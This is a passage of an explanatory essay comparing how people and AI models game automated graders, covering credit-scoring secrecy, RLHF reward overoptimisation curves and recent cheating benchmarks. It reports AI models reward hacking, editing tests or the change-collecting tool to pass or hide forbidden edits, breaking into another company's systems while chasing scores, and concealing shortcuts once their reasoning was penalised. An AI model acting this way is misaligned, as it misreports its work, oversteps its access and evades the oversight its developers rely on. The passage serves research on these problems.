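Secrecy worked fairly well in Kenya. When the standard rule was kept secret, its error was $3.78, compared with $3.66 in weeks when participants had no reason to change their behaviour. Participants who had to guess how a high earner or an intelligent person uses a phone mostly guessed wrong. Across the challenges, 61% of the average changes in behaviour went in the opposite direction to the one rewarded. When participants could see the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though most of these individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

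But each challenge lasted only a week, and nobody got a secret challenge after seeing the formula for the same characteristic. Determined people can spend longer working out a secret rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who tested a lender's secret rule for several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that secrecy also favours insiders who know how the scoring works. It also withholds information that people could use to improve, as it did for freelancers on the website with a hidden formula.

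A scorer could reveal part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the scorer truthfully announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, an examiner might say that the pass mark is 60, 65 or 70. Choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard in general, though an examiner with three possible marks could compare the options. The scorer could also pick the rule at random after people have done the work, but then they can't know how the scorer will judge them, and letting them know is much of the point of openness.

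A lender can also use an adjusted rule and keep it secret. In Kenya, the adjusted rule was at least as accurate as the standard one while the rule stayed secret, so a lender would have lost no accuracy by using it, and would have lost less if the formula had leaked.

### Lowering the stakes

People in Kenya changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the payment, so halving the payment would halve the gaming. It would reduce wasted effort even more, because under the researchers' formula, someone who makes half the change expends only a quarter of the effort. In the pass-mark example, if the value of a pass is cut from 10 to 5, only candidates above 55 can gain from gaming, instead of everyone above 50.

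A smaller bonus changed nothing in the ten-hour example because that writer was going to work ten hours anyway and only had to choose between real work and padding. The Kenyans had to make an extra effort to send more texts, so a smaller payment made doing so less worthwhile. Lower stakes should therefore reduce gaming that takes extra effort, such as learning a template, more reliably than gaming that saves effort, such as scanning ten books and putting them in one pile.

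Lower stakes also weaken the incentive to improve. The organisation that calculates a score often doesn't control what depends on it. Pearson, for example, can't change how much an Australian visa matters to applicants, but the Australian government could let a high score in one skill make up for a near miss in another. That would give many applicants less reason to memorise an essay.

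## People and AI models under the same kind of grader

An applicant for an Australian visa has a good reason to memorise an essay that an AI will grade. Developers also train AI models against AI graders, and the models pick up some of the same habits as people, such as padding their answers.

### How a model learns from a grader

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a grader, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes many answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a simpler method called best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

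*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting its gaps or quirks instead of improving the intended outcome. This is gaming, but it need not be intentional. If long answers happen to score well, training makes long answers more common, whether or not the model has any notion of a grader.

### Quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a proxy score can diverge from the target when a model is optimised for the proxy. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" grader instead. They trained smaller graders on its verdicts, then optimised language models to score well with the smaller graders. The small grader's score was the proxy, and the gold grader's score was the target.

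As optimisation went on, the small grader's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. α reflects how much the model gains from training, and β reflects how strongly the grader's errors reduce that gain as d grows. Researchers estimate α and β from data. The logarithm is natural.

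Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The gold score is zero before training, rises to 1.0 when d is 1, and peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7. It then falls to 1.0 when d is 5, zero when d is 7.4, and −1.5 when d is 10, while the small grader's score rises steadily throughout.

The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies infinitely fast improvement. Best-of-n has a slightly different formula, d(α − βd). The researchers chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

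Quality declined less with larger graders and with graders trained on more comparisons. Making the language model larger hardly changed the point at which quality peaked. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because simple random error in the grader would slow the improvement but not reverse it.

### What later research changed

Later work confirmed the pattern of quality rising and then falling, and found ways to reduce the decline. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several graders helps. But a flawed grader doesn't always produce this pattern. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites work from 2025 in which quality could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A grader that gives every answer 10 points too many still ranks the answers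 correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm.

The 2022 study left open exactly how the amount of human feedback affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the KL divergence, or d². Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings little benefit and may do harm. More comparisons raise the limit, but slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments, raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests. The researchers used a large AI grader in place of people and chose among answers a model had already written, so they have yet to test the formula with human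 judgements or by training a model's weights.

If the same holds for people, less coaching could be enough to make an essay grader's scores unreliable when it was built on a few hundred human-marked essays rather than many thousands. But nobody seems to have plotted such a curve for people. That would require giving students different amounts of coaching for a machine-scored exam, then having human readers mark the same essays.

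### Speed of search

Perelman's team got scores for 38 nonsense essays, while in the 2022 experiment there were up to 60,000 answers to choose from for each question. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten drafts typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 60,000 about 4.3. Few people would produce an answer that unusual by luck, so the human cases are a poor guide to how extreme a model's answers can become.

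AI models are a better guide to what the tricks look like. Length raised scores on e-rater, and Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Wahi describes a system whose instructions were revised to score higher with an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Chasity Miller, the Comcast agent, used the words her software rewarded but did not think she had become better at her job.

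People also make good use of the few attempts they get. Dana Simmons could form a theory and test it, so she did not need thousands of homework answers to work out that Edgenuity rewarded keywords. The models in the 2022 study were too weak to plan like this, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold for models that could. Newer models can both plan and make many attempts. Ozer and Nti (2026) recount in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* how AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into another company's systems while looking for ways to raise their scores.

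### The cost of effort

Unlike a student who has to spend evenings memorising a template, a model in training doesn't get tired or bored. Even so, how hard honest work is compared with gaming the grader seems to matter for both, so the human cases are a fairly good guide on this point. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Judges classed 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking, but the share fell when the agents had more data, probably because an honest solution was then easier to find. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student likewise studies when studying is the easiest way to get a good grade.

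People's behaviour is a worse guide to how a model responds to lower stakes. A person may not bother to learn a template for a small reward, but if a developer halves every score a model receives, the same answer still scores highest. The closest equivalent is to limit how far training can move the model. Gao and colleagues penalised distance from the starting model and found that this worked only as well as stopping training early.

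### Knowledge of the grader

People often have mistaken beliefs about what an AI grader rewards, and they can keep them for years because they rarely get to test them. A model in training gets a score for every answer, so training doesn't reinforce habits that don't raise the score. The freelancers who split up contracts without knowing whether it helped are therefore a poor guide to the habits a model learns in training.

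Still, a model can learn something about its grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in a single training environment, models visibly hacked the reward only once researchers could also detect that the models had learned the difference between the score and the real task. This resembles a pupil who works out what the grading software counts and then exploits it.

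Agents working on a new task may also have to guess how they'll be graded. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), fourteen models worked on long engineering tasks without seeing the grader. They tried to get the score without doing the work in only 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%). In one of these, the agent tried to hide forbidden changes by editing the tool that collected its changes. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the final check used its own clean copy of the code. In *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests designed to measure cheating, Grok 4.7 cheated most, at an overall rate of 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11.2%. The two benchmarks' tasks differ too much for the gap between their rates to show that hiding the grader prevents cheating.

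Keeping a grader's rules secret can also backfire with people. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants could earn more by overstating the result of a die roll, but they risked an audit and a penalty. When they didn't know the rules of the audit, they overstated their rolls by more if the auditor was a machine than if it was a person. An employer who hides an AI grader's rules to deter gaming might therefore encourage some of it.

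### Pride, norms and instructions

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants write instructions for reporting die rolls, with higher reported numbers earning more money. Other people and several language models were then asked to carry out the instructions. When told to cheat fully, about half of the people refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while the models overwhelmingly complied.

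Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and newer ones differ widely. Ozer and Nti gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but one of its tests rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that a task was accepted only if all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other three cheated in 65 to 86% of attempts. GPT-5.6 cheated most, although it had never chosen a shortcut when the researchers asked what it would do in a hypothetical dilemma.

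"Cheated" may be too strong a word here, because the instructions conflicted. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Some reward hacking may therefore resemble what an employee does after hearing two different accounts of what the boss wants. But in *CheatBench*, telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating without ending it.

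The telephone solicitors who saw less checking made more false claims, but in Ozer and Nti's experiment, a note that a human auditor would review every change had no clear effect on the models. Findings about pride and deterrence in people are therefore a poor guide to how any particular model will behave, and even a model's stated principles may not predict what it does.

People are also less restrained about cheating when a machine does it for them. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, about 95% of people reported their own die rolls honestly. When people instead set a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. A student who would be ashamed to pad an essay might readily ask a chatbot for whatever version scores highest, and the chatbot would search for that version much faster than the student could.

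### How tricks spread

A coach's video about a new template can reach thousands of candidates, but each has to find it, believe it and learn the text. When a trick raises a model's score in training, the model's weights change to make the trick more likely in later answers, and every copy of the trained model has those weights. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison is suggestive but covers only one family of models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common.

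Forums and coaches are a poor guide to this process. Their advice is more like the tricks that developers add to a model's written instructions. Wahi points out that people can read such instructions, compare versions and withdraw a bad one. Pearson's staff can likewise read a public template, whereas a trick stored in a model's weights is hard to find by inspection.

Repeated updates to the grader also affect people and models differently. Pearson's candidates moved to new templates after each release of the detector, and they could still remember the old ones. A developer can retrain the grader and restart from a copy of the model that never learned to exploit the old version. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that restarting from the original model in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for improvement. Repeated retraining reduced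 the gap between score and quality, but the benefit began to level off after three rounds.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

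The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, measured by how often related terms appeared in its reasoning. But its solutions showed 26% more of the features associated with reward hacking. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut, rather than mentioning far fewer of them. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as much as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

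When someone penalises the visible sign of a behaviour, people also change the sign and keep the behaviour. Writers who add mistakes to get past an AI detector don't otherwise change how they write, and Amazon workers who scan items for each other still take their breaks. But a penalty can change the behaviour itself if the evaluator sees the act and not just a sign of it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers relied less on an AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it, and their performance suffered. They were right to expect a penalty for using the AI, since evaluators penalised three extra uses of its advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

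The comparison with people fails in two ways. First, a worker who stops mentioning a shortcut knows about it and decides to keep quiet, whereas training makes the penalised words less likely without requiring any such decision. Second, a developer who penalises written reasoning spoils a useful source of evidence, whereas an employer could never read a worker's thoughts. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated identified the test as contradictory in their reasoning in 95% of attempts, but clearly disclosed it in 27%.

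Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which no employer can do with a worker. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people often cheat when a task is going badly. The researchers used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity associated with things going badly, then tracked it while models attempted difficult or impossible programming tasks. The pattern grew stronger in the steps before a model cheated. Moderately weakening it reduced cheating in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, but weakening it further made the model misread failed tests as passes. In another model, the pattern was just as strong in attempts that failed without cheating, so it is not a reliable sign of cheating.

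### A missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have let people and models adapt to the same AI grader and then compared the results. Köbis and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions, but no AI graded the work. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), one language model graded stories by people and models without being told which were which, and it gave the human stories lower and more varied scores. But none of the stories were written to score well with that grader.

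The comparison between people and models is therefore an analogy. Researchers could test it directly by giving both the same writing task, grader and number of scored drafts. People would earn a bonus for high scores, while the models would be trained on their scores with reinforcement learning. Human readers who couldn't see the scores would then mark every draft to show whether quality peaks at a similar point for both.
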